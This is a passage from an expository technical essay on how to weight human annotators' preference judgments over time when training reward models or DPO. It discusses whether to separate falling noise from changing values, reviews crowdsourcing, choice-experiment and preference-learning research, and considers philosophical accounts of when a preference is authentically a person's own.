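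A designer also can't put negative weights directly into the weighted log-likelihood of a reward model. The fit would keep improving as the model gave Bob's chosen answer a smaller and smaller probability, so no best-fitting reward would exist. The designer would have to swap the two answers first, or train on the inferred probability that each answer is better.

When the designer derives weights from the noise scale β, an early vote never counts against what the annotator chose, because β stays positive. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the output with the higher reward are β_t|r_A − r_B|, so a vote counts in proportion to β when it is cast. If practice raises β from 0.2 to 3, a later vote on a given pair counts fifteen times as much as an early one. Whether an annotator's first judgments should count a little, not at all or in reverse therefore depends partly on which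 model the designer adopts.

### Testing the model and timing the checks

Jung and colleagues tested their model on people who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They kept 63 workers who had each labeled at least 20 items that experts had also labeled. The workers averaged 163 labels each, though three submitted more than 600. The model's input was each worker's sequence of right and wrong answers, as determined by the experts' labels. The researchers fitted the model to the first ten answers, then predicted, one label at a time, whether the next would be right. For comparison, they made the same predictions from each worker's running accuracy, the share of answers so far that were right.

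The model assigned better probabilities than running accuracy did for all but seven workers. The researchers also used its predictions to produce new relevance labels, presumably by reversing a worker's judgment when the model predicted an error. These labels matched the experts 79% of the time, compared with 71% for labels based on running accuracy and 59% for the workers' original labels. But the researchers made no prediction when the estimated probability was between 30% and 70%, so the 79% covers only fairly confident predictions, and part of the gain over the original labels comes from leaving out the other cases.

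The model also needs expert answers throughout, which designers rarely have. *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* (Jung and Lease, 2015) compared using all of a small set of gold items at the start with keeping some for regular checks. The comparison covered 49 workers from the same source, who averaged 134 labels each. Regular checks tended to give better predictions when there were fewer than 25 gold items.

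Bob's weight depends on when a designer tests him. Over his first ten tasks, he averages about 46% accuracy. If a designer tested him on ten gold items at the start and never updated the result, all his votes would get a weight of about −0.17, although his later ones should get nearly +1. If the designer tested him only in the third month, his early errors would get a weight of +1.

One version of Jung and Lease's method gives steadily less weight to the judgments it can't verify between gold items. The k-th judgment after a gold item is weighted by 1/k, so the weights fall to a half, a third and a quarter until the next gold item resets them. Jung and Lease used these weights to train the model that predicts a worker's accuracy. If a designer also applied them to comparisons, a judgment's weight would depend more on how recently someone had checked the annotator than on the judgment's date.

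### When the reference is the designer's opinion

Jung and Lease state that their method is for objective tasks in which each item has a single correct label. Comparisons of frank and soothing answers don't meet that condition. If the designer writes the reference answers, an annotator who gives up their own view to follow the rubric produces the same record as Bob. Both match the reference 31% of the time at first and 73% later, so a model that receives only matches and mismatches has to treat them alike.

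The effect can be severe. The annotator in the earlier example chose frank answers 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second. If the designer's reference answer is always the soothing one, the annotator's reliability rises from 30% to 70%, and the weight of each vote rises from −0.847 to +0.847. The table shows the result for 100 early and 100 later votes if they all bear on whether frank or soothing answers are better.

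| | Designer's reference: soothing | Designer's reference: frank |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each early vote | −0.847 | +0.847 |
| Weight of each later vote | +0.847 | −0.847 |
| Total from 100 early votes (70 frank, 30 soothing) | 33.9 for soothing | 33.9 for frank |
| Total from 100 later votes (30 frank, 70 soothing) | 33.9 for soothing | 33.9 for frank |

The annotator changed sides, but in each column the early and late halves agree completely. With a soothing reference, log-odds weighting counts the early votes for frankness as evidence for soothing answers, exactly as strong as the later votes for them. Dropping the early votes would at least leave them out of the result instead of reversing them.

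More flexible models have the same weakness. Mou and colleagues, for example, built a system that decides whether to classify an item itself or pass it to a human expert. It uses a recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, to track the expert's recent right and wrong answers. This lets it adapt to lapses and recoveries that no simple formula describes. But it still scores the expert against fixed labels, so it can account for changes in the expert but not in the right answers. If a designer revises the rubric halfway through a project, an annotator who keeps applying the old one perfectly will suddenly appear unreliable.

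Gold items are less of a problem when they test facts, such as whether an answer contains an invented reference, but the resulting reliability score can mislead if the designer applies it to other kinds of judgment. Someone who missed most invented references in their first week may have had sound views on tone that week. A designer can limit the damage by estimating reliability separately for each kind of judgment. Where the only available standard is an opinion, the designer can also avoid using it to reverse anyone's votes.

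### Other annotators as the reference

Comparing annotators with their peers means the designer doesn't have to supply the answers. Dawid and Skene's method does this when it has no gold items. However, Jung and Lease warn that agreement among workers can't protect against collusion or a bias that the whole crowd shares. Rubric training can move a whole crowd in the same direction without collusion.

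Weighting annotators by their agreement with others can favour judgments made after they learn the rubric, even if the designer supplies no gold items. Suppose a designer scores an annotator against the majority of five others, and all six independently choose frank answers 70% of the time. The annotator matches the majority 63% of the time. If training moves all six to 30%, that figure stays the same, even though everyone has reversed their preference. If training instead moves all six to 10%, the annotator matches the majority 89% of the time. The log-odds weight of each vote then rises from 0.55 to 2.12, so later comparisons count almost four times as much as early ones.

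Someone who joins a group that has already learned the rubric may look like Bob for a different reason. Their first comparisons disagree with the trained majority, and their later ones agree as they pick up the group's standard. The designer's choice of peers sets the standard that annotators are judged against. If the peers had never seen the rubric, an annotator who moved towards it would appear to be getting worse, and their early comparisons would receive more weight.

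Peer agreement can't settle which side of a divided group is right. In the two-answer version of Dawid and Skene's model, swapping all the inferred answers and replacing each reliability p with 1 − p leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. So a camp that prefers frank answers could be 80% reliable and its opponents 20% reliable, or the reverse. Designers usually resolve this by assuming that most annotators do better than chance, which in practice favours the larger or more active camp.

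In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves, which requires no outside reference. They argue that monitoring by experts works poorly for preference annotation because people may legitimately prefer different answers, so there is typically no true label. In their model, an annotator judges some comparisons carefully and answers the others at random.

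Suppose an annotator takes care with a share η of comparisons and, when careful, always gives the same answer to a given pair. If the annotator sees the pair twice, and takes care or not independently each time, the probability of the same answer is

(1 + η²)/2

If repeated answers match 62.5% of the time at first and 90.5% later, the share of careful judgments has risen from 50% to 90%. The designer could then give later comparisons more weight without deciding which answers are right.

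However, weighting by self-consistency would give a high weight both to someone who follows the rubric mechanically and to someone who steadily rejects it. The annotator who moved from 70% frank to 30% was equally consistent in both halves, so the two halves would get equal weight, which at least avoids using one half to discount the other.

### Weights fixed by date

Many designers use simpler rules that require no estimate of reliability. They can weight everything equally, drop a warm-up period, favour early comparisons, or discount old ones by a constant factor. All these rules except equal weighting reduce the amount of data that the designer effectively has. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

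(Σ w_t)²/Σ w_t²

This is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision, assuming that all the comparisons are independent and equally noisy. For an annotator who makes 500 comparisons, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Weight of the first comparison relative to the last | Share of total weight on the first 100 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 20% | 500 |
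| Drop the first 100 | 0 | 0% | 400 |
| Count the first half three times | 3 | 30% | 400 |
| Discount old comparisons by 0.999 at each step | 0.61 | 16% | 490 |
| Discount old comparisons by 0.99 at each step | 0.007 | 1% | 196 |
| Discount later comparisons by 0.99 at each step | 151 | 64% | 196 |

A factor of 0.99 halves a comparison's weight every 69 steps, so the first of 500 comparisons has 0.7% of the weight of the last. This reduces the effective sample from 500 to 196 and makes the standard error of a simple average about 60% larger. If the annotator's judgment hasn't changed, this loss of precision brings no benefit.

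The best way to weight judgments over time depends on how they change. Bob improves quickly and then stays at about the same level, so his ideal weights rise from −0.8 to 0.76 in twenty tasks and hardly change after fifty. Dropping the first twenty tasks and weighting the rest equally comes close to these ideal weights. Discounting by 0.99 per task fits him badly, because it gives task 100 only about 5% of the weight of task 400, although he is equally accurate at both. A constant discount makes more sense when judgments keep changing throughout a project.

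Favouring early comparisons carries the opposite risk. It would suit an annotator whose attention declined steadily, but it would give the most weight to the judgments Bob was most likely to get wrong. The effective sample size is 196 whether the discount favours early or late comparisons, so it can't help a designer choose between them, because it measures how much data a rule uses and not whether that data reflects the standard the designer wants.

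The unit of time also has a large effect, so a discount factor has no clear meaning unless the designer states what counts as one step. Suppose the annotator makes the 500 comparisons over ten days, 50 a day, and the designer applies a factor of 0.99 per day instead of per comparison. Comparisons from the first day then keep 91% of the weight of those from the last, and the effective sample size is almost exactly 500.

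### Discounting old preferences when training language models

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built exponential discounting into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They argue that ordinary DPO treats changes in preferences as random noise and gives outdated comparisons as much influence as recent ones. Their version, non-stationary DPO, starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which rewards can change over time. The aim is to learn the rewards at the present time, T. Each comparison from time t therefore receives a weight of

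γ^(T−t−1)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. The most recent comparisons, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1, and the weight falls by the factor γ with each earlier step. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary DPO. The researchers don't assume any particular pattern of change, only a limit on how much the rewards can change in total. Under that and some further assumptions, they prove an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one for time T.

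In the frank-and-soothing example, with 500 comparisons and γ = 0.99 per comparison, the second half would carry about 93% of the weight. The fitted reward difference would be −0.71, much closer to the −0.85 from the second half alone than to the 0 that equal weights give. As Son and colleagues intend, discounting finds the current preference without the designer having to know when it changed.

The experiments on non-stationary DPO simulated drift by changing the source of the labels partway through existing datasets, either suddenly or gradually. Some experiments switched between two reward models that differ in areas such as safety and reasoning, and others switched between the opinions of different groups of people. Non-stationary DPO significantly outperformed methods that ignored the labels' dates, and it matched ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same.

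The tests show that the method can recover the most recent standard, but the researchers had already decided to aim for that standard, describing present preferences as the most important. Someone who regarded the original labels as correct could reverse the dates and the weights, and the same method should recover the earlier standard about as well. The causes of drift that Son and colleagues mention include new information, cultural trends and changes in who is being asked. These are good reasons to prefer recent answers for an assistant that should reflect current public opinion. They apply less clearly when an annotator's latest comparisons differ from the first because the designer trained the annotator in the months between.

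## Telling falling noise from changing values

Whether to discount a trained annotator's early comparisons depends on whether their choices only became less noisy or their values changed. If only the noise fell, the early and later comparisons reflect the same values, but the early ones do so less precisely. If the values changed, the two sets disagree, and a single reward function can't represent both. The choices alone are often consistent with either explanation.

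### Why a stronger preference looks like a less noisy one

Choices depend only on the product of the noise scale β and the difference in reward. If an annotator starts choosing soothing answers more reliably, they may have become less noisy or may now care more about comfort. Collecting more comparisons can't separate these explanations. Economists who study choices face the same problem, and Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* that researchers usually just set the scale to one.

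With two features, the data become more informative. Suppose the reward depends on an answer's warmth and accuracy:

β(r_A − r_B) = b_w × (difference in warmth) + b_a × (difference in accuracy)

Each coefficient b is β multiplied by the value the annotator places on the corresponding feature. In this example, the early coefficients are 0.5 for warmth and 0.4 for accuracy. The table shows how often the annotator chooses answer A with these coefficients and with two possible sets of later ones.

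| Pair | Early (0.5, 0.4) | Later (1.0, 0.8) | Later (0.4, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is one unit warmer, accuracy equal | 62% | 73% | 60% |
| A is one unit more accurate, warmth equal | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| A is one unit warmer, B one unit more accurate | 52% | 55% | 31% |

If the later coefficients are (1.0, 0.8), both have doubled, and accuracy still counts 0.8 times as much as warmth. Doubling the noise scale β, which means less randomness, fully explains this. If they are (0.4, 1.2), accuracy counts three times as much as warmth. A change in β can't produce this result because it multiplies both coefficients by the same number. It also can't explain why the annotator switches sides on the last pair.

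Even a change in the ratio between the weights on accuracy and warmth doesn't show which value changed. If β tripled, the annotator cares as much about accuracy as before but only a quarter as much about warmth. If β fell by a fifth, they care as much about warmth as before but almost four times as much about accuracy.

When the coefficients change in proportion, early and later comparisons favour the same answers, so weighting them differently has little effect on the ranking and mainly affects precision. If the early coefficients are half as large as the later ones, an early comparison carries only about a quarter as much information about the annotator's values as a later one.

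The size of the coefficients still matters in the last stage of training. If a model starts out giving the warmer answer and the more accurate one equally often, and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, ideal optimisation would make it give the warmer answer 73% of the time with the early coefficients and 88% with the doubled ones. A designer who mistakes falling noise for stronger feeling will therefore push the model further than the annotator's values justify, unless they also adjust τ.

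### Testing whether the coefficients changed in proportion

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere developed the standard way to compare two sets of choices despite this problem in 1993. Applied to annotation, the test fits two models to the dated comparisons. One model uses the same values throughout and lets only the noise scale differ between periods. The other estimates every coefficient separately for each period. The designer then calculates

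2(L_separate − L_scaled)

where each L is the highest log-likelihood that the model can reach. If only the noise changed, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (T − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom, for T periods and p coefficients. With two periods and two features there is one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 rejects proportional change at the 5% level. If the data pass this test, the designer can go on to check whether a difference in scale improves on a model with no change at all.

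A small sample can easily pass the test even when the values have changed. Suppose every pair differs by one unit in both warmth and accuracy, and in half the pairs the warmer answer is the less accurate one. Detecting the change from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.2) with 80% probability would take about 350 comparisons from each period, assuming the comparisons are independent.

The test also covers only the features the designer measured. If an annotator starts to care about humour, and humour is unrelated to warmth and accuracy, their choices will look less predictable and both measured coefficients will shrink by about the same proportion. A designer using the test would then mistake the change in values for rising noise.

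### What surveys of repeated choices have found

The best evidence from this kind of test comes from choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in features such as price. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, reanalysed five transport surveys from four countries. Each participant made eight to sixteen choices, such as between a faster journey and a cheaper one. The order was randomised for each person, so a hard question was as likely to come early as late.

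The researchers found no general increase in noise as the surveys went on. In some samples the noise fell, as it would if people were learning. But in eight of the nine samples, a model in which all coefficients varied from task to task explained the choices better than one in which only the scale varied, so noise wasn't the only thing that changed. Most of the extra variation had no clear direction. The researchers also acknowledge that their simpler tests don't account for each person making several choices, and this omission can make differences look more certain than they are.

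Adjusting for noise barely altered the estimated trade-offs. In one sample from Atlanta, the scale rose by 23% over eight tasks, but the estimated value of an hour's travel time was $8.12 without the adjustment and $8.09 with it. If annotators are similar, a designer who has good reason to think that only the noise changed can weight all comparisons equally and lose little.

In one of the Danish samples, a habit looked like a change in noise. Many of the 1,725 people who weren't commuting simply picked the option on the left in the first task, which made their choices easy to predict. This preference faded quickly, and the estimated scale dropped by 65% between the first task and the second, as if people had become careless. An annotator who starts out the same way would seem to become noisier just as they begin to read the answers properly. Designers can guard against this by randomising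 which answer appears on the left and estimating a separate coefficient for position in each period.

Averages can also hide differences between people. Campbell and colleagues asked 624 people in Ireland to make 16 choices about paying to protect rare fish in a lake. Their model assigned people probabilistically to seven groups: one in which nothing changed, three in which preferences changed early, late or both, and three in which the noise in their choices did. About two-thirds were stable throughout. The rest were split roughly equally between people whose preferences changed and people whose noise changed.

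That division is somewhat uncertain. The researchers included no group for people who changed in both ways, and they chose the boundaries between early, middle and late tasks partly because those boundaries fitted the data well. They also note that an apparent change in noise could be a proportional change in preferences.

Studies of learning and fatigue often disagree. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) trace part of the disagreement to how researchers model differences between people. They found that allowing for unobserved differences in both preferences and noise can change how large the effects of task order appear. For example, suppose half the annotators choose frank answers 60% of the time and half choose them 40% of the time, and practice moves these figures to 90% and 10%. Everyone has become much more decisive, but the pooled share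 is still 50%, so a model that treated annotators as identical would show no change.

The order of the questions can affect both preferences and noise. *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) reports a large experiment on improving tap water that separated the effects of a question's position in the sequence from the effects of the particular questions before it. The experiment produced robust evidence of order effects. Showing people the choices in advance changed the pattern of order effects in their preferences but didn't remove it. An annotator might find a moderately warm answer cold after a run of effusive ones. Showing every annotator a varied sample of answers before the first comparison might reduce such effects but probably wouldn't eliminate them.

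### What a changed ratio leaves open

Suppose a designer has enough data to establish that an annotator's coefficients moved from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.2), where the second coefficient is for accuracy. The annotator may have learned to notice errors. If they always cared about accuracy as much as they do now, but at first perceived differences in it at a third of their real size, the early accuracy coefficient would be a third of the later one. The improvement in perception would then look like a change in values.

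Fatigue could produce the same numbers. Comparing two answers on several qualities takes effort, and a tired annotator might check the facts and ignore the tone. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that when people in their surveys concentrate on fewer features as the tasks go on, this could reflect either learning or fatigue. The annotator may also have followed a rubric that puts accuracy first, without changing their own view.

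The later comparisons would deserve more weight if people learn as they go, while the early ones might deserve more if people become tired or compliant. *Polarization of Tastes*, by Gajderowicz and Grotkowska, describes a similar dilemma in a survey that asked people to make 144 choices about jobs. The initial choices may be undistorted but not robust, while the later ones may reflect either consciously formed preferences or fatigue.

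### Why behaviour alone can't settle the cause

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this difficulty also arises outside annotation. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

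"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Whatever a person wants, there is some planner, or way of turning wants into actions, that would produce the behaviour observed. Suppose an annotator always chooses soothing answers. They might want soothing answers and choose well, want frank answers and always choose the opposite, or have no preference and follow a habit. Watching the annotator for longer wouldn't rule out any of these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

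Choosing the simplest explanation does not seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The strange explanations are very simple by this measure, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person with particular values and biases takes a longer program. Reversing both the values and the planner in that account gives the person the opposite values, and the result is about equally simple. This argument is less rigorous than the proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

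The result also applies to annotators who change, because the framework allows behaviour to depend on everything that happened before. An annotator whose coefficients moved from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.2) could have kept the same values and become better or worse at acting on them, or could have acquired new values.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't be learned from observation. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions. Few would dispute that an annotator who approves an invented reference has made a mistake. It is much easier to dispute the assumption that an annotator's first opinion about tone is their real one, or the assumption that their last one is.

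### Learning from someone who is still learning

With stronger assumptions, a machine can learn values from people who are still discovering what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which a player learns which option is best by trying options with unknown average payoffs. In the paper's version, a person proposes an option to a robot, the robot decides which option to use, and only the person sees the payoff.

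A robot that has a model of how the person learns can interpret early choices instead of weighting them up or down. If the person tries an option once and then abandons it, the robot can infer that the payoff was probably poor, whereas an ordinary reward model would count the first choice in the option's favour.

The researchers tested this with simulated people who each followed one of five learning rules and chose among four options five times. They compared a robot that was given the person's rule with one built to assume that the person already knew the best option and sometimes chose another by mistake. For three of the five rules, the second robot's estimate of the payoffs was worse than if it had ignored the choices.

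A robot that knows a person is learning can still lower that person's payoff if it has the wrong model of how they learn. One simulated person usually chose the option with the best average payoff so far. Over 50 rounds, a robot with the right model raised this person's total payoff by 2.13. Robots that expected other kinds of learner lowered it by 0.11 to 2.20, and one that expected no learning lowered it by 3.95.

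The easiest people to help weren't always the best learners. Someone who keeps an option after a success and switches at random after a failure does rather badly alone, but each of their choices reveals the last payoff. With a robot's help, this person did almost as well as the best unaided learner. A consistency check would give this person a low score for switching so often, even though the switches carry most of the information.

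The method assumes that the options' average payoffs stay the same, that the person experiences a payoff after each choice, and that the robot has a reasonable model of how the person responds to payoffs. Annotation mostly fails to meet these assumptions. Chan and colleagues do prove one result with a weaker requirement. If the person most often picks the option with the best average so far, a robot that keeps making the person try every option can eventually find the best one.

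They acknowledge that their simple learning rules are stand-ins for real human behaviour. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the approach to people who avoid risk, but the robot must be given the form of the bias and must observe the rewards.

Annotators seldom experience the results of the answers they choose, so their switches are less informative than those of someone playing a bandit. A more basic problem is that the method assumes fixed payoffs, and so assumes that rubric training didn't change the annotator's values. A designer therefore can't use it to find out whether training changed them.

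### Repeated pairs and random order

Designers can learn more by deciding in advance which comparisons to collect. The most useful addition is a set of pairs that each annotator judges several times, both within a week and months apart. Repeats within a week measure noise at that stage, while the longer gaps make it possible to measure change.

The next table shows what to expect from three annotators who judge the same 100 pairs early and late. For simplicity, each annotator has the same probability of choosing the frank answer on every pair in a given period.

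| | Steady annotator | Falling noise | Changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answers, early → late | 70% → 70% | 45% → 5% | 70% → 30% |
| Pairs that switch from frank to soothing | 21 | 43 | 49 |
| Pairs that switch from soothing to frank | 21 | 3 | 9 |
| Same answer to a repeat in the same week, early → late | 58% → 58% | 50.5% → 90.5% | 58% → 58% |

The steady annotator switches often, but equally in both directions. The other two switch mostly towards soothing answers, so the direction of their switches doesn't distinguish falling noise from changed taste. The repeats within each week can help separate the two. In the falling-noise column, consistency rises sharply and the majority favors soothing answers from the start. In the changed-taste column, consistency stays the same while the majority reverses.

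Real annotators may become less noisy and change their values at the same time, so the designer should still run the test of proportional coefficients. Annotators' memory of their earlier answers can also inflate agreement between repeated judgments. Separating repeats by a few days and many other pairs would reduce this problem, as would changing which answer appears on the left.

Annotators can seem to change when only the answers they judge have changed. To prevent this, designers can set aside a fixed collection of answers at the start and give each annotator pairs from it in a different random order throughout the project. They can also have new recruits judge the same pairs in the final month. If the new recruits and experienced annotators agree with each other but not with the early judgments, something other than practice probably changed, such as public opinion or the instructions.

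### Crossing practice with a rubric

None of this shows whether practice or the rubric caused a change, because annotators usually get both. A two-by-two experiment would separate their effects. The designer would randomly assign annotators to practice on few comparisons (perhaps 20) or many (perhaps 1,000), and to work with or without the rubric. Those without the rubric would choose the answer they prefer and get no gold items or other feedback that could teach them the designer's standard. All four groups would then judge the same test pairs.

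Choice shares depend on both noise and values, so the designer should compare the ratio of the accuracy coefficient to the warmth coefficient, because β cancels out of it. In the running example, this ratio rises from 0.8 to 3. The table lists four clear patterns the experiment could produce.

| Little practice, no rubric | Much practice, no rubric | Little practice, rubric | Much practice, rubric | Likely explanation |
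|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Relative values did not change |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | Practice changed the judgments |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | The rubric changed them at once |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | Long work with the rubric changed them |

If the ratio is 0.8 everywhere but practised annotators are more consistent, practice has reduced noise. The designer can pool early and later comparisons with some confidence, at least on these two features.

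If practice raises the ratio with or without the rubric, the rubric isn't the cause. The annotators may have learned to notice errors, or they may have stopped considering tone. Repeating the test after a day's rest would help identify fatigue. Planting known errors in some answers would show whether practised annotators catch more of them.

A jump after only 20 comparisons with the rubric suggests compliance, since people rarely revise their values so quickly. But a rubric can also remind someone of a consideration they accept as soon as they see it.

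If the ratio rises only after annotators have worked with the rubric for a long time, they may have become better at applying it or may have adopted its standard as their own. These two explanations have very different implications for whose values the later comparisons express, but the four groups' choices would look the same either way.

Actual results would probably be a mixture. Suppose practice multiplies the ratio by 1.5 without the rubric and by 3 with it. Practice alone then accounts for a factor of 1.5, and combining it with the rubric accounts for a further factor of 2.

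The main threat to such an experiment is that people who dislike the rubric may quit before finishing 1,000 comparisons. Collecting a short set of comparisons from everyone before random assignment would show whether those who quit had different views from the start. The designer should also invite those who quit to take the final test. The number of annotators limits precision, rather than the number of comparisons, because a thousand judgments from one person show only how that person responded.

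### Asking again, and asking two questions

The designer can test whether an annotator has absorbed a rubric or is only applying it by taking the rubric away. Some weeks later, the annotator would judge new pairs of the same kind, this time asked to choose the answer they would want for themselves. If their ratio goes back to 0.8, they had only been applying the rubric, whereas if it stays at 3, the change has outlasted the instruction.

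A lasting change in a rater's judgments could still be either a new skill or a new taste. Comparing changes in how the rater judges accuracy and tone could help tell which. Lasting improvement at catching planted errors is probably a skill, while a lasting dislike of warm openings in equally accurate answers is more likely an acquired taste.

The designer can also ask two questions during the project, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which does the rubric favour?" Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs of answers, each with one warmer answer and one more accurate one. They say the rubric favours the accurate answer in 95 pairs, but they prefer it themselves in only 40. This annotator understands the rubric but doesn't share its priorities. If they instead prefer the accurate answer in 90 pairs, they either agreed with the rubric already or have come to agree with it, and the designer would need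 preferences collected before training to tell which.

The two questions can interfere with each other. An annotator who has just identified the rubric's choice may repeat it as their own to appear consistent, or choose differently to show independence. Asking the questions on different days, or about different random halves of the pairs, would reduce this interference. Annotators also need to know that their personal answers won't affect their pay, since those who suspect a loyalty test have a good reason to agree with the designer.

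### Consistency checks and non-attitudes

Explaining a change in answers by falling noise or changing values assumes that the annotator had a preference at the start, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many responses express none. They take the idea of non-attitudes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Respondents without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with no opinion looks the same as someone who has considered both answers and finds them equally good, because both choose each answer half the time. If an annotator starts out choosing this way and later chooses firmly, they may have formed a preference where none existed.

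Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for genuine preferences. An annotator should respond similarly when the same item appears again later, when its wording changes, when the order of presentation changes, and when different items concern the same issue. The researchers recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but keeping preferences that people construct on the spot and interpreting them cautiously, because these carry some information.

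The researchers used a language model that measures text similarity to find similar items that the same person had rated in existing datasets. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 37%.

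The PluriHarms figure needs care because it rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged that one prompt should score higher than the other. A 15-point gap in those cases may be a sensible distinction. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are better evidence, and 17% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

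The researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator, and removing those with high ratios flipped 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, if both halves rated equally many prompts.

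Stricter raters tended to be more consistent, with a strong correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating. Part of this could be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 out of 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so designers can't easily screen for consistency when hiring raters.

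The new verdicts aren't necessarily better than the old ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

The checks also can't distinguish a settled personal view from a well-learned rule. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the designer meant emotional support. Thorough rubric training is designed to produce the same consistency. An annotator who has learned that accuracy comes before warmth will give the same answer next month, whatever the wording or order, and will apply the rule to related cases. A beginner who is still weighing frankness against comfort may fail several checks while honestly trying to work out what they think.

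If a designer used these checks to set weights, the trained annotator's later comparisons would count as genuine preferences and the beginner's as weak ones. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that another mark of a genuine preference is that it predicts what people actually choose, which rubric training doesn't guarantee. A designer could test this by letting annotators pick one of two unlabeled assistants for their own use, one trained on their early comparisons and the other on their later ones.

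## When an early or a later judgment has the better claim

An annotator who compares an assistant trained on their early judgments with one trained on their later judgments may well prefer the second, but the reason matters. Practice may have taught them to judge better, or the rubric may have given them the taste they now use to choose. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide when a preference is truly a person's own, which help to tell these cases apart. They don't settle how much weight the designer should give the preference, because a judgment can be entirely the annotator's own and still be of no use to a designer who asked for something else.

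### What makes a preference someone's own

Everyone's values have causes, so the designer having had less time to influence early judgments doesn't by itself make them more authentic, though it can make them seem so. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the point that nobody is self-made, so an account of autonomy has to explain which influences leave a person's values their own.

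Christman later framed the answer as a test in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. A value is a person's own if they could examine it, knowing how they came to hold it, without feeling deeply alienated from it. Someone who is alienated from a value wants to reject it and feels it as an outside force. Christman imagines a woman who had suppressed the memory of being tortured by kidnappers and discovers that the torture is the only reason she is devoted to revolutionary politics. If this knowledge would lead her to disavow the cause, her devotion is not autonomous.

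Christman's later test depends on the person's attitude to the value, given its history, and not on their attitude to the history alone. People can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave them. Christman's 1991 conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*, put more emphasis on the process. They require that the person did not resist the development of the desire, and would not have resisted it if they had paid attention. An annotator who would have objected to monthly gold items, but is now glad of what they learned from them, fails the 1991 conditions and passes the later test. Neither version gives a judgment a better claim merely because it came early.

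Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines what he calls adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, yet he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice when the process that shaped those wants has pre-empted the choice.

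Something similar could happen in annotation. Suppose annotators at first prefer answers that give exact page numbers for quotations, but none of the models in the project can supply them reliably. After a few months, the annotators may come to see page numbers as fussy. Developers who relied on a reward model fitted to the later comparisons would then have no reason to fix the fault.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, describes this kind of adaptation as unconscious and agrees with Elster that it undermines autonomy. An annotator who knowingly stops expecting page numbers because current models can't provide them is in a different position, and can start expecting them again when models improve. Elster's worry is usually a reason to favour early judgments, since adapting to a model's limits takes time. But newcomers may already have adapted if years of using chatbots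 have taught them to expect flattery.

Accounts based on information tend to favour later judgments. For Richard Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of his essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, full information and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. This idealised person, A+, then says what they would want the ordinary A to want. Zhuang (2025) disputes this account in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, summarising it as the view that whatever A+ wants A to desire is good for A.

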